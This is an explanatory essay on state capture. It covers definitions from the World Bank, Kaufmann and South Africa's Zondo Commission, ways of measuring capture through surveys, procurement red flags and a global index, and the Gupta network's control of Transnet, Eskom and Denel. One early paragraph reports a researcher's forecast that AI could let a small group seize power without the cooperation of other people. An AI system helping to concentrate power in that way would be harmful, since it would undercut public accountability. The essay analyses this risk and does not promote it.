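# State capture: how private networks gain hidden control of public bodies, and whether AI vendors could

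## What state capture is and how it differs from a coup

State capture is a form of corruption in which a narrow network, usually of business people and politicians, gains control of public decisions, or decisive influence over them, and uses it for its own benefit. The constitution stays in force, elections go ahead, and public offices keep their names and formal powers. The term took on its present meaning around 2000, when economists and political scientists at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development were studying corruption in the former Soviet bloc. It later became an everyday phrase in South Africa through the Gupta brothers' dealings with President Jacob Zuma's government and the judicial commission of inquiry that Judge Raymond Zondo chaired from 2018 to 2022.

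In a coup d'état, soldiers or other state insiders illegally and openly remove the people who govern and take their places. In Chile on 11 September 1973, the armed forces bombed the presidential palace, and by the end of the day a military junta was in charge. Nobody could doubt that power had changed hands, or who now held it. State capture leaves the rulers in office and redirects their decisions, one appointment or contract at a time, often over years. Even a citizen who follows the news closely can see what looks like ordinary government.

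### Speed and visibility

This contrast runs together two questions: how fast control passes, and whether outsiders can see who has it. The answers can come apart.

The Chilean coup was fast and visible. The change in Hungary after 2010 was slow and visible. Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority to pass a new constitution and rewrite the rules for courts, media and elections, and the opposition and foreign observers could follow the votes in parliament as they happened. A transfer of power can also be fast and hidden. After US President Woodrow Wilson suffered a severe stroke in October 1919, his wife and his doctor concealed how ill he was, and for months she decided which papers reached him. State capture in South Africa was slow and hidden. The Gupta network built up its hold on public companies and ministries over several years, while the ministers and boards whose decisions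 it steered kept signing them as their own.

"Hidden" here refers to who decides and why. The acts themselves are often public, as when a government announces a new minister or a state company names a winning bidder. But outsiders cannot see that somebody else picked the minister, or that the bidder helped to write the terms. The four combinations can also overlap. Scholars often describe Hungary as a case of state capture too, since open changes to the law can make room for much less open favours to allies.

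It is hard to take over a government both quickly and secretly, because many people must normally cooperate, and any of them may refuse or talk. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work for which a small group now needs other people. The group could then gain control without a coup, while elections and laws formally remained in place. This is a forecast, and Hadshar added that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its level at the time.

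### Capture, administrative corruption and influence

*Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank working paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, distinguishes three ways a firm can get what it wants from the state. In administrative corruption, the firm bribes officials to change how they carry out existing laws and rules. In state capture, it makes private payments to officials or politicians to shape the rules themselves. In influence, it shapes the rules without such payments.

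Suppose a country imports its cement, and the law requires every shipload to pass a strength test at the port. If an importer bribes the inspector to pass a load that failed, that is administrative corruption. The law itself hasn't changed, so the importer will have to pay again when the next bad load arrives.

Suppose instead that the importer pays members of the parliamentary committee that is revising the law, and they add a clause that reserves import licences for companies with their own terminal. Only this importer has one. This is state capture, because the law itself now shuts out the importer's rivals. Officials at the port don't need to be bribed to turn those rivals away, since they are enforcing the law.

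Influence can produce the same clause without any payment. The importer was a state company until a few years ago, and its chairman used to run the ministry. The ministry asks him for comments on the draft and adopts them.

Neither the size of a bribe nor the rank of the person who takes it determines whether it counts as state capture or administrative corruption. In *State Capture in Transition*, their 2018 submission to the South African Commission, Hellman and Kaufmann classify both a small payment to a traffic policeman and a large bribe to a politician who exempts a big firm from a regulation as administrative corruption. In both cases the rule stays the same and only its application changes. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, describes the difference between state capture and administrative corruption as one of kind. Economists had treated firms as "takers" of the state's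 rules, and he and Hellman wanted to draw attention to firms that were "shapers" of them.

The distinction arose when post-communist states were handing out property and rewriting their basic economic laws at the same time. A firm that secured a favorable clause could lock in rents (income above what a competitive market would pay) for many years. According to Kaufmann, the things for sale included parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions. Court decisions fit that list less well, since judges spend most of their time applying rules that others made. Making rules and applying them were never quite as separate as the distinction suggests, and they are considerably harder to separate in the South African case.

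### Regulatory capture and the question of intent

Hellman and Kaufmann based their idea partly on an older, narrower one. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires the regulation that applies to it, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained from it.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as the result or process by which regulation, in its text or its application, turns consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. This must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", a condition that *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) quotes in full. Under this definition, a regulator with too few staff, or with a mistaken theory of how banks behave,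 may suit the industry for years without being captured, if the industry did nothing to bring that about.

People easily skip this step, as they have with a letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the older the commission grew, the more it would see things as the railroads did. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested lawyer predicted capture. It doesn't show whether the commission went on to behave as he expected.

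They make a similar complaint about more recent work. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the US limits on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He took this to mean that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but a rule can also last because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public likes it, and the large firms' silence fits all three explanations.

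Dávid-Barrett applies the same requirement to state capture. She argues that without some evidence of intent and action by the captors, one cannot tell a captured government from an incompetent one. An investigator therefore has to find the mechanism (who appointed whom, who drafted the terms, who paid) and show that it produced the outcome, rather than just list who benefited.

### Firms and ruling parties as captors

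The first studies of state capture described businesses buying politicians. Dávid-Barrett thinks this picture probably always overstated the separation between businesses and politicians. The anthropologist Janine Wedel described "institutional nomads" in 1990s Russia, who moved back and forth between public and private posts depending on which offered advantages and which rules they wanted to avoid. With such people, it is hard to tell whether business is capturing the state or the state is capturing business.

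Since then researchers have also applied the term to capture led by politicians, whose motives tend to differ from those of business groups. A business group mostly wants public assets and contracts. A ruling party or president may want money too, but also wants to stay in power, partly because losing office would expose the leaders to prosecution. Dávid-Barrett classes Hungary under Orbán as capture led by politicians. Russia moved from capture led by business to capture led by politicians. In the 1990s the oligarchs dominated the privatisation of state property. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* opens with Vladimir Putin telling business leaders in July 2000 that they had largely formed the state themselves, through political structures under their control. Putin then used his office to decide which oligarchs would keep benefiting.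 South Africa had features of both types, with a business family at the centre and a president who, on Dávid-Barrett's reading, helped it partly because he needed protection from earlier corruption scandals.

The 2000 definition of state capture depends on a private payment to a public official. This makes it hard to apply when politicians are the captors, because there may be no outside party to pay them.

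### The Commission's definition

The Commission's terms of reference did not define state capture. The South African government explains in its published answers on the inquiry that the country's law has no formal definition either.

It considered the World Bank definition and found it too narrow, because buying the content of laws was a small part of what witnesses had described. Suppose the invented cement importer wants to supply a state dam project. It leaves the procurement law alone and gets a friend appointed chair of the dam authority. The friend replaces the head of purchasing, and from then on the importer wins every tender, although the rules are unchanged. Under the 2000 scheme, this would have to count as a long run of administrative corruption. Yet the importer now has lasting control over a public body, which is much closer to what people mean by capture than to a bribe at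 the port.

The Commission therefore built its definition around control of institutions. It described a project in which a fairly small group, with collaborators inside and outside the state, conspired to redirect public resources for its own gain. In its final report, quoted by the anti-corruption research programme GI ACE, the Commission wrote that the group acted "criminally and in defiance of the Constitution". The wider text, partly reproduced in SowetanLIVE's book extract *State capture was only the first step* (2023), lists the main methods as strategic appointments and dismissals and a reorganisation of procurement, the process by which public bodies choose their suppliers. Besides enriching itself, the network sought to secure its future power over the political order.

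Others have widened the concept in the same direction. *State Capture Analysis*, a World Bank paper, defines state capture as private actors shaping policies or their implementation, whether or not they make illegal payments. Dávid-Barrett distinguishes three areas that captors try to control: policymaking, policy implementation, and the institutions that hold the powerful to account, such as courts, auditors and the media.

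In paragraph 69 of Part VI, volume 2, of its report, the Commission sets out nine features that state capture in South Africa normally involves. In plain words they are:

1. People direct public power and public money to private and corrupt advantage instead of the public good.
2. A network of people inside and outside government acts illegally and unethically to bring this about.
3. The network has improper influence over appointments to public posts and removals from them.
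4. It manipulates the rules and procedures by which government takes decisions, to make corrupt gains easier.
5. It deliberately weakens oversight bodies and exploits gaps in regulation, so that it need not answer for wrongdoing.
6. It deliberately weakens law enforcement and intelligence agencies at the top, which shields the scheme and leaves its opponents with less power.
7. Powerful politicians, including members of the ruling party, support the network or let it carry on.
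8. Professional firms such as auditors, lawyers and advisers help to disguise the scheme and protect its proceeds.
9. The network uses disinformation and propaganda to draw attention away from itself and discredit its critics.

Hellman and colleagues treated changing the rules as the whole of capture, but the Commission lists it as one of nine features. Several of the others protect the capture by keeping auditors, prosecutors and the public from finding out or from acting on what they know. Because the Commission wrote "normally", a case can lack one of the features and still qualify. The Commission did not say how many are enough.

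State capture can be partial. The Commission's definition covers control over the political order "or significant parts of that order", and in paragraph 12 the Commission rejected the argument that a state is captured only if a network controls the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. That stricter test would also lead to odd results, because a network that controlled the judges too would be unlikely to face a judicial inquiry.

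### Whether capture has to be illegal

The Commission and the originators of the term disagree on whether capture must be illegal. The Commission ties capture to unlawful gain by a network that acts criminally and whose project is "intrinsically unconstitutional". Kaufmann holds that capture is often legal.

His reason is that if capture means shaping the law for private benefit, a successful captor will make the law permit what he does. A definition that required a crime would therefore miss the most successful captors. In a piece for Results for Development, where he is a senior fellow, Kaufmann describes captors as using their influence to make otherwise unethical conduct "perfectly legal". Hellman and Kaufmann told the Commission much the same in 2018, citing lobbying, campaign finance and financial regulation as areas in which an elite can decide for itself what counts as lawful.

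The argument is strong, but it makes capture harder to distinguish from influence. In 2000, Hellman and colleagues used private payment to separate the two. If capture can be legal and can include lobbying, some of what they called influence now counts as capture. The cement importer's chairman, whose comments the ministry adopted without any payment, had only influence under the 2000 scheme but might be a captor under Kaufmann's later view. Some other criterion must then distinguish him from any company that answers a public consultation. The candidates are terms such as "undue" and "improper", on which people disagree. Dávid-Barrett uses "improper" and accepts that legitimate lobbying exists. In practice, because lawbreaking can no longer be the test, the evidence of intent and of harm to the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for matters more.

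The gap is narrower than it first appears because the Commission was describing capture in South Africa, where the constitution requires public bodies to buy goods and services through a fair, transparent and competitive system. A captor there who got a convenient statute through parliament could still be in breach of the constitution. In a country without such a clause, the same statute might make the captor's conduct lawful.

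Whether a company that sells to the government counts as capturing the state can depend on the definition used. The Commission's definition excludes a company that lawfully wins its contracts and lawfully advises on the rules that govern them. Kaufmann's definition could include such a company, but only with evidence that its influence was undue.

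## Post-communist economies: measuring hidden influence

Economists first tried to measure state capture in the countries that abandoned communism around 1990. Capture is hard to measure because neither the firm that buys a clause in a law nor the politician who sells it discloses the deal. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence in surveys of managers, procurement records and expert ratings of countries.

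### Why laws and decrees came up for sale

Under communism the state owned nearly all enterprises, and ministries told them what to produce. In the 1990s governments passed much of this property to private owners while still writing the company, tax, banking and customs rules that would apply to those owners. Ismail (2025) notes that new laws and new business elites took shape together. Anyone who got rich early could try to shape the rules while they were still being drafted. In a settled market economy, a firm that wants a special clause usually has to get an existing law amended, and the people who benefit from that law will resist.

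Russia's "loans for shares" scheme shows how much one decree could be worth to a handful of firms. In August 1995 President Boris Yeltsin signed a decree under which banks lent the government money and held shares in large state companies as security. The government didn't repay the loans, and most of the shares ended up with the banks or their affiliates. Some banks ran auctions in which they also bid. Oneximbank organised the auction for 38 percent of the metals company Norilsk Nickel and won it with a bid of $170.1 million, $100,000 above the starting price. This doesn't prove that anyone paid for the decree.

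Kaufmann encountered a more ordinary kind of corruption when he opened the World Bank's mission in newly independent Ukraine. He needed an office, there was no property market yet, and a senior official at the Ministry of Real Estate asked him to commit to depositing tens of thousands of dollars in a private account in Vienna. He walked out and complained to the prime minister's office. He then organised surveys of firms in Ukraine and Russia, which produced something like a price list of bribes for permits, phone lines and loans. Prices in Russia were about twice as high on average.

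These were all payments to get around existing rules. Many economists at the time saw the post-communist state as a "grabbing hand", whose officials squeezed money out of fairly helpless firms. Kaufmann and Joel Hellman, then at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), suspected that this view left out the most powerful firms, and designed a survey to test their suspicion.

### The 1999 survey

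For the World Bank and EBRD's Business Environment and Enterprise Performance Survey, interviewers visited firms in 22 countries, from the Czech Republic to Kyrgyzstan, between June and August 1999 and spoke face to face with owners or senior managers. Kaufmann later gave the number of countries as 21, but the 2000 paper lists 22. *Intervention, corruption and capture* (Hellman and Schankerman, 2000), which analyses 20 of the countries, puts the sample at more than 3,000 firms, with 125 to 150 in most countries and 550 in Russia. Most of the firms were private, though quotas ensured that some state-owned and foreign-owned firms took part.

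Because a manager who admits to bribery is confessing to a crime, interviewers asked what share of annual revenue "firms like yours" typically spend on unofficial payments to public officials. Managers could then answer from experience without saying anything about their own companies. The researchers asked about revenue rather than profit because they thought revenue estimates were more reliable.

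Hellman and colleagues point out that the number of firms that pay is a poor measure of state capture, because one powerful monopoly might control more of the state than many weaker firms that bid against each other. They therefore measured separately how many firms paid for rules and how many felt the effects.

For the effects, managers rated how strongly each of six practices had affected their own business:

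- private interests buying votes in parliament
- private interests buying presidential decrees
- the central bank mishandling funds
- private interests buying court decisions in criminal cases
- private interests buying court decisions in commercial cases
- private interests making illicit contributions to parties and election campaigns

Answers ranged from no impact to a very significant impact. For each practice, the researchers calculated the percentage of a country's firms that answered "significant" or "very significant". The country's capture economy index is the simple average of the six percentages. For example, percentages of 30, 25, 10, 10, 15 and 30 would give an index of 20.

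Interviewers asked how often each firm made unofficial payments to influence the content of new laws, decrees or regulations. Hellman and Schankerman count a firm as a "captor" if it answered "sometimes" or more often. Captors were a minority in every country.

The index split the countries into two groups of eleven. The high-capture group was Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Croatia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Latvia, Moldova, Romania, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Across this group, more than a quarter of surveyed firms reported that capture had significantly affected their business. The low-capture group was Albania, Armenia, Belarus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Poland, Slovenia and Uzbekistan. Albania and Romania were closest to the dividing line. Kaufmann's later remark that the Baltic countries largely avoided the problem fits Estonia and Lithuania but not Latvia.

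The low-capture group includes both the most advanced reformers, such as Hungary and Estonia, and some of the least advanced. Hellman and colleagues suggest that in Belarus and Uzbekistan the private sector was too small, and the rulers too powerful, for firms to capture much. Most high-capture countries were in between. They had liberalised and privatised a good deal, but had made much less progress with courts, regulators and other institutions that could restrain the new owners.

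Hellman and Schankerman add a measure of how concentrated the buying of laws and decrees is. It equals one minus the share of captors among firms that report being significantly affected by such sales. If 4 of 40 affected firms are captors, concentration is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. If 30 are captors, it is 0.25. In their view, concentrated buying does more damage. When many firms have similar influence, their demands may partly cancel out, whereas a few dominant firms can preserve the distortions they profit from.

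### What captors gained and others lost

Captors in the survey tended to be new private firms with less secure property rights, which doesn't fit the simple picture of old communist managers buying control of the state. New firms whose property the state protected badly were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms with better protection. The firms that had influence without paying were mostly large enterprises, often state-owned, that had inherited their contacts from the old system. In the 2003 journal version of the paper, Hellman and colleagues specify that captors were mainly large new firms competing against influential incumbents.

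In the invented cement trade from the previous section, the former state company got its clause because its chairman used to run the ministry. A newer importer without that connection might decide that paying members of parliament was the only way to gain similar influence.

Buying rules helped firms only in the high-capture countries. There, captor firms' sales grew faster than those of comparable firms, and their property and contract rights became more secure. In the low-capture countries, firms that tried to buy rules did worse than others. Captors needed enough officials to be selling, because a bought rule is of little use if no official can reliably deliver it. Bribes paid to bend existing rules brought no specific benefit anywhere.

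Other firms lost out, and Hellman and colleagues estimate that the enterprise sector as a whole grew about ten percentage points less over three years in the high-capture countries. They also found that captors who bought protection for themselves seemed to hold back improvements in the security of everyone else's property. This could become a vicious circle, in which weak courts push new firms into paying for protection and the firms that have it no longer need better courts.

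Hellman and Schankerman found that more economic reform went together with better governance, as firms judged it, in low-capture countries but not in high-capture ones. These results suggest that a powerful owner may prefer a court that rules in his favour to a fair one, although many advisers had expected the new private owners to demand fair courts and clear rules once they had something to protect.

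I trust the direction of these findings more than their size. The growth estimate compares two groups of countries that differed in many other ways. The interviews also took place less than a year after the Russian financial crisis of August 1998, which hurt several economies in the high-capture group.

Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev avoided that difficulty in *Laws for Sale* (2005) by comparing regions within Russia. They read regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000, rather than interviewing managers, and counted the special favours, such as tax breaks, given to named firms. They treated a region as more captured when a few firms collected most of the favours. Politically powerful firms performed better. In captured regions, firms without connections did worse, small businesses grew less, and the region was less able to raise taxes. But they found no evidence that capture reduced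 a region's overall growth. These findings agree with the survey about who wins and who loses, but leave the ten-point figure in doubt.

The cause of capture is just as hard to establish. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could shrink the capture economy by 15 to 30 percentage points. A free press may well expose captors, but captors also have reason to buy newspapers, so capture could also reduce press freedom. Kaufmann himself cautions that the link between political competition and lower capture doesn't prove causality.

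### Answers about other people's bribes

The capture economy index depends on what managers believe about payments between other firms and politicians, which few of them can have seen. A big scandal in the news just before the interviews could raise a country's index even if its politics had not changed. Fear could lower it. In Belarus or Uzbekistan, managers who were afraid to criticise the government would have produced the same low scores that the authors attribute to a small private sector.

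Hellman and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They describe the index as firms' speculation about other firms' improper conduct, and as less reliable than firms' reports of their own payments, so they used the captor question instead of the index to estimate how capture affected a firm's growth. They defend the index only as a relative guide to how firms in different countries perceive the problem. They also report that the ranking hardly changes when the courts and the central bank, whose place in a measure of rule-making is debatable, are left out. That addresses an objection about definitions, but the remaining questions are still about bribes paid by others.

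Managers in one country may also simply complain more than managers in another. Hellman and Schankerman refer readers to a companion paper by Hellman, Jones and colleagues, *Measuring governance, corruption, and State capture*, for checks on this bias.

The captor question has the opposite weakness, because it relies on firms to admit paying. Captors who deny it are counted as ordinary firms. If they grew as fast as the captors who admitted it, they would raise the comparison group's average growth, and the survey would understate the gains from capture.

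Both questions also assume that a private firm does the buying, so they miss capture led by politicians. *The Networked Phenomenon of State Capture* (Fierascu, 2017) gives the example of Hungary, which was in the low group in 1999. If a governing party later steered contracts to its friends, a manager could truthfully answer that nobody had bought a vote or a decree.

### Hungary: capture in procurement records

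In *From corruption to state capture*, Fazekas and Tóth (2014) used Hungarian public procurement announcements from 2009 to 2012 instead of opinions. They searched each tender for "red flags", signs that the buyer may have arranged the result, and combined them into a Corruption Risk Index.

A very short deadline is one such sign. If a public body allows five days to prepare a bid for a complicated bridge, only a firm that knew about the tender beforehand will be ready. Procurement researchers also commonly look for a single bid in a market with many suppliers, a call for bids that the buyer never published, and conditions that only one supplier can meet.

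The steps so far measure the risk of corruption. To look for state capture, Fazekas and Tóth calculated this risk for each organisation and mapped the whole network of public buyers and suppliers, linking each buyer to the suppliers it had awarded contracts. They then searched for clusters of high-risk organisations with many links to each other, which they called the domain of state capture.

An invented example shows why the map matters. Two small countries each have five public buyers and ten suppliers. Every buyer awards ten contracts and every supplier wins five, so each country has 50 contracts. Ten of the 50 have red flags in each country.

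In the first country, each buyer awards two suspicious contracts, and each of the ten goes to a different supplier. In the second, the dam authority and the roads agency award five suspicious contracts each, and the same two firms, Alpha and Beta, win all ten. Alpha wins three from the dam authority and two from the roads agency, and Beta wins the other five.

| | Scattered corruption | Capture |
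|---|---|---|
| Suspicious contracts, whole country | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Suspicious share at the dam authority and roads agency | 20% each | 50% each |
| Suspicious share at the other three buyers | 20% each | 0% |
| Highest suspicious share at any supplier | 20% | 100% (Alpha and Beta) |
| Buyer–supplier pairs with a suspicious contract | 10 | 4 |

These two countries look the same by national corruption rate, but the map shows a difference. The captured country has a high-risk group of four organisations, with both buyers linked to both firms, while the rest of its procurement is clean. The country with scattered corruption has no such group. Scattered corruption requires better checks everywhere, but in the captured country an investigator would start with the people who run the dam authority and the roads agency, and ask who appointed them.

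Now suppose that all five suspicious contracts from the dam authority go to Alpha, and all five from the roads agency go to Beta. Every percentage in the table stays the same, but the group of four has split into two pairs. This looks more like two local arrangements than one network with a hold on both agencies. Fazekas and Tóth were interested in this difference because Viktor Orbán's party centralised political power after winning the 2010 election. They compared the clusters over time to see how this affected the centralisation of capture.

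Red flags can also have innocent causes. An understaffed dam authority may publish its tenders late and leave bidders little time, year after year. Incompetence alone wouldn't obviously favour Alpha and Beta, but the cluster might reflect a small market if they are the only firms in the country that can build a spillway. An investigator can check whether similar bodies buy the same things under normal conditions, and whether Alpha and Beta have ties to politicians or lose their contracts when the government changes.

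Fazekas and Tóth partly answer this objection by limiting their claims. Their index measures the risk of corruption, not proven corruption, and they presented the Hungarian results as evidence that the approach is feasible and useful. They also published their data so others can test different flags or cut-offs. But a cluster can't show who is in charge. The same cluster could form if two firms control a pair of agencies, or if a party uses the agencies to enrich two loyal firms.

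### A State Capture Index for 172 countries

Procurement data as detailed as Hungary's exist for only some countries, and they cover only what governments buy. Kaufmann wanted a measure for the whole world. His State Capture Index covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, in nine periods of three years. It involves no new interviews. He combined 19 existing variables in three groups:

- **Rule of law:** corruption in the legislature, the judiciary, the executive and the media, and the high court's lack of independence. These five ratings come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that relies largely on country experts.
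- **Political access and policy:** six more V-Dem ratings, which cover whether wealth brings political power, whether parties disclose donations, vote buying, whether public spending serves particular groups, whether politicians give reasons for their policies, and how widely they consult.
- **Enabling environment:** four of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Kaufmann helped to create, and four figures for the share of income and wealth held by the richest 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

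Within each group he ranks the countries from 0 (least capture) to 100 (most). A country's index value is the average of its three ranks:

State Capture Index = (rule of law + political access and policy + enabling environment) / 3

He then compared the result with a conventional measure, the Control of Corruption indicator, on the same scale. For 2020 to 2022, the two differed by at least 10 points for 78 countries and by more than 15 points for 42, about a quarter of the total. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands did well on both. The United States and Chile had low to moderate corruption but considerably more capture, while Greece and Slovakia had more corruption than capture. High-income countries as a group had a smaller lead over poorer countries on capture than on corruption.

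Kaufmann finds this unsurprising because older corruption measures mostly detect bribes and stolen funds, so they miss capture by legal means. Bribery is also riskier than legal means in a country with working courts.

The finding compares rankings, so "more capture than corruption" means that a country does worse against other countries on capture than on corruption. It doesn't mean that its firms buy more laws than permits. If rich countries as a group rank higher on one scale than on the other, other countries have to rank lower, and Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa do score somewhat lower on capture than on corruption.

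Part of the gap may also come from how Kaufmann built the index. Inequality makes up half of the third group, and so about a sixth of the total. Suppose a country ranks at 20 on everything, including corruption, except inequality, where it ranks at 80. Its enabling environment comes to (20 + 80) / 2 = 50, and its index value to about (20 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 30. It appears ten points more captured than corrupt, even without evidence that its rich citizens bought any rules. High inequality may make capture easier, which is a reason to expect capture but not an observation of it. Including inequality also makes the full index a poor tool for studying whether inequality leads to capture, which is one of the uses Kaufmann proposes.

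Perception bias affects experts as well as managers. An expert who has read for years that a country is captured may rate its courts and media accordingly. Kaufmann replies that nobody can observe capture directly, so any measure has to use proxies. He advises readers to ignore differences of less than about 5 to 8 points, accepts that others may prefer different variables or weights, and says the index can't replace detailed work inside a country. Results for Development adds that countries with similar scores may have different captors and different captured institutions.

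The index also uses a broader definition of capture than the 1999 survey did. It counts rulers as possible captors, and autocracies tend to score high, which Kaufmann thinks is at least partly because of how the index is built. The survey put Belarus and Uzbekistan in the low-capture group because private firms there had so little power, so the two measures don't form a single series. Kaufmann himself worries that without limits on the broader definition, no country could count as free of capture.

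The index is more reliable for tracking changes within one country, because the method stays the same. In 61 countries the score changed by at least ten points between the first and last periods. Capture rose substantially in Hungary, Russia and Turkey, and fell in Ukraine over the last decade or so of the data. Armenia's score climbed and then dropped sharply. Kaufmann takes these reversals as evidence that a country moving towards capture or away from it can change direction.

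### Influence without a bribe or a rigged tender

Most of these methods would miss the cement company's chairman, whose comments the ministry copied into the law. He paid nobody, so the survey wouldn't count his firm as a captor, and there was no tender to check for red flags. If he was skillful, the law will also look like ordinary policy.

Some researchers have asked about influence without mentioning money. In the 2002 round of the survey, managers rated how much influence various groups had on recent laws that affected their business. Hellman and Kaufmann subtracted the rating for the manager's own business association from the rating for people with close personal ties to political leaders, and called the difference "crony bias". A World Bank working paper, *Beyond Political Connections*, estimates firms' influence with a statistical model that allows for errors in the answers. More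 influential firms were more likely to report few competitors, and had higher sales and fewer workers relative to sales. Capture could explain this pattern, but so could ministers listening to well-run firms because they have grown large.

Share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's answers. The economist Raymond Fisman compared how companies' shares reacted at times when rumours spread that Indonesia's President Suharto was seriously ill. Shares in companies with close ties to Suharto fell further in value. Investors evidently believed that much of these companies' value depended on Suharto staying in power. But the method requires a stock market and a sudden shock, and it can't show what Suharto did for the companies.

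After Tunisia's 2011 revolution, the new authorities confiscated the firms of former President Ben Ali's family. Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora matched 220 of these firms with tax records and with the regulations on who could enter which industry. Kaufmann summarises the results as pointing to capture that benefited the family's businesses. The regulations had always been public, but the researchers had a list of the family's firms only because of the confiscation. In South Africa, a judicial inquiry put much of the comparable evidence on record.

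## The Gupta network: control through appointments and contracts

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta grew up in Saharanpur, in northern India. Atul moved to South Africa in 1993, and the family built a computer business there, then added mines, a newspaper and a television channel. Duduzane Zuma, a son of Jacob Zuma, worked for them as a young man and later became their business partner. His father was president from May 2009 to February 2018.

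Most of the public money that reached the family came from state-owned enterprises. Transnet runs the freight railways, ports and pipelines, Eskom generates nearly all the country's electricity, and Denel makes weapons. Transnet and Eskom were both in the middle of huge investment programmes, with single contracts worth billions of rand. (A US dollar bought about 7 rand in 2010 and about 15 in 2016.)

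The president chooses the minister of public enterprises. The minister picks the boards of state-owned companies, with the cabinet's approval, and the boards oversee the executives who sign contracts. Anyone who could sway the president's choice of minister therefore had a way to influence purchasing at all these companies.

The network's first method was simpler. According to the State Capture Commission's *Part VI Vol. 3*, it worked with provincial officials to invent projects, then sent the money straight to its own companies abroad. In October 2011, for example, the Free State province's agriculture department gave a contract to a company called Nulane without competitive bidding. The Commission concluded that the contract's main purpose was to move public funds to the Guptas. This was ordinary theft with official help, and it needed a new project each time, whereas control over appointments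 at Transnet or Eskom could produce contracts for years.

### Access to the president

The Guptas received ministers and officials at their family compound in Saxonwold, a wealthy suburb of Johannesburg. Themba Maseko, who ran the government's communication service, told the Commission that Zuma phoned him in 2010, while Maseko was on his way to the compound, and asked him to help the family. Ajay Gupta then demanded that the government's advertising budget, about R600 million a year, go to the family's new newspaper, *The New Age*. Maseko refused. A few months later Zuma had him moved out of the job.

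The family also seemed to know about appointments before they happened. The Commission devoted a chapter to the case of Fikile Mbalula, who told leaders of the ruling African National Congress (ANC) in 2011 that the Guptas had congratulated him on becoming sports minister before Zuma told him.

The evidence for some of these episodes is weaker than for others. Vytjie Mentor, an ANC member of parliament, said that in October 2010 Ajay Gupta offered to make her minister of public enterprises if she would cancel South African Airways' route to India. He denied it in several affidavits but never testified, and the rest of the family also refused to appear. Despite his absence, the State Capture Commission still checked her account. It compared her story with flight records, inspected the house, and looked into whether her hosts had served her mutton curry. Other witnesses contradicted her on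 several such details.

### A minister who said no

Barbara Hogan was the minister who held the post Mentor described. When Transnet's chief executive left in early 2009, Hogan and the board wanted to fill the vacancy by the normal process. Hogan testified that Zuma would accept only Siyabonga Gama, the head of Transnet's freight rail division. Corruption Watch's *Zondo final report* (2022) recounts that Transnet was investigating Gama at the time over a security contract he had approved irregularly, and that the board saw this as an obstacle to his promotion. Zuma denied trying to impose Gama, but the Commission rejected his denial.

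The post had no permanent holder for about two years. Transnet dismissed Gama for misconduct in June 2010. On 31 October 2010 Zuma dismissed Hogan and gave her ministry to Malusi Gigaba, who soon replaced most of the Transnet board.

South African presidents can dismiss ministers at any time without giving a reason, and Zuma changed his cabinet often. Newspaper readers in November 2010 would have seen Hogan's removal as part of an ordinary reshuffle. It looks like a step towards control of Transnet only to someone who knows about the two-year private argument over Gama.

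### Eskom and Denel

On 11 March 2015 Eskom's board suspended most of the company's top management: the chief executive, Tshediso Matona; the finance director, Tsholofelo Molefe; and two other senior executives, Dan Marokane and Matshela Koko. The board didn't accuse any of them of wrongdoing. It said it wanted an inquiry into Eskom's power cuts and finances, and that the inquiry would be freer while they were away.

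This sounded reasonable at a time of constant blackouts. But Suzanne Daniels, an Eskom lawyer, told the Commission that Koko had taken her the day before to meet Salim Essa, a businessman who worked closely with the Guptas. She said Essa already knew which executives the board would suspend. Koko denied her account. He was the only one of the four suspended executives to get his job back, and the others left with settlements.

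In April 2015 Lynne Brown, who had succeeded Gigaba as minister of public enterprises, moved Brian Molefe from the top job at Transnet to the same job at Eskom. (He isn't related to the suspended finance director.) Anoj Singh, Transnet's finance chief, followed a few months later. The network no longer had to win over Eskom's managers, because it could transfer people it already knew.

Eskom's new management soon helped the Guptas buy a coal mine. The mine, Optimum, belonged to the commodities group Glencore and was losing money on its contract to supply an Eskom power station. Molefe refused to raise the price and pursued a penalty claim of about R2.2 billion, and the mine went into business rescue, a form of bankruptcy protection. Tegeta, a Gupta company, then bought Optimum's parent for R2.15 billion. In April 2016, days before the purchase price was due, Eskom paid Tegeta about R660 million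 in advance for coal.

The case against Molefe depends on how differently Eskom treated the two owners of the same mine, because taking a hard line with a supplier is part of a chief executive's job and power companies do sometimes pay for coal in advance. The Commission found that money from crime had funded almost the entire purchase. It also reported that the Guptas' company Oakbay held 29.05 percent of Tegeta and a company called Mabengela held 28.53 percent. Duduzane Zuma, the president's son, owned 45 percent of Mabengela, so he had an indirect stake of about 13 percent (0.45 × 28.53) in Tegeta while Eskom was helping it buy the mine.

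The removals at Denel followed the same order. Brown appointed a new board in July 2015. In September the board suspended the chief executive, Riaz Saloojee, along with the finance chief and the company secretary, over Denel's purchase of an armoured-vehicle maker. All three left without a completed disciplinary hearing. A few months later Denel announced a joint venture in Asia with VR Laser Asia, which belonged to Essa.

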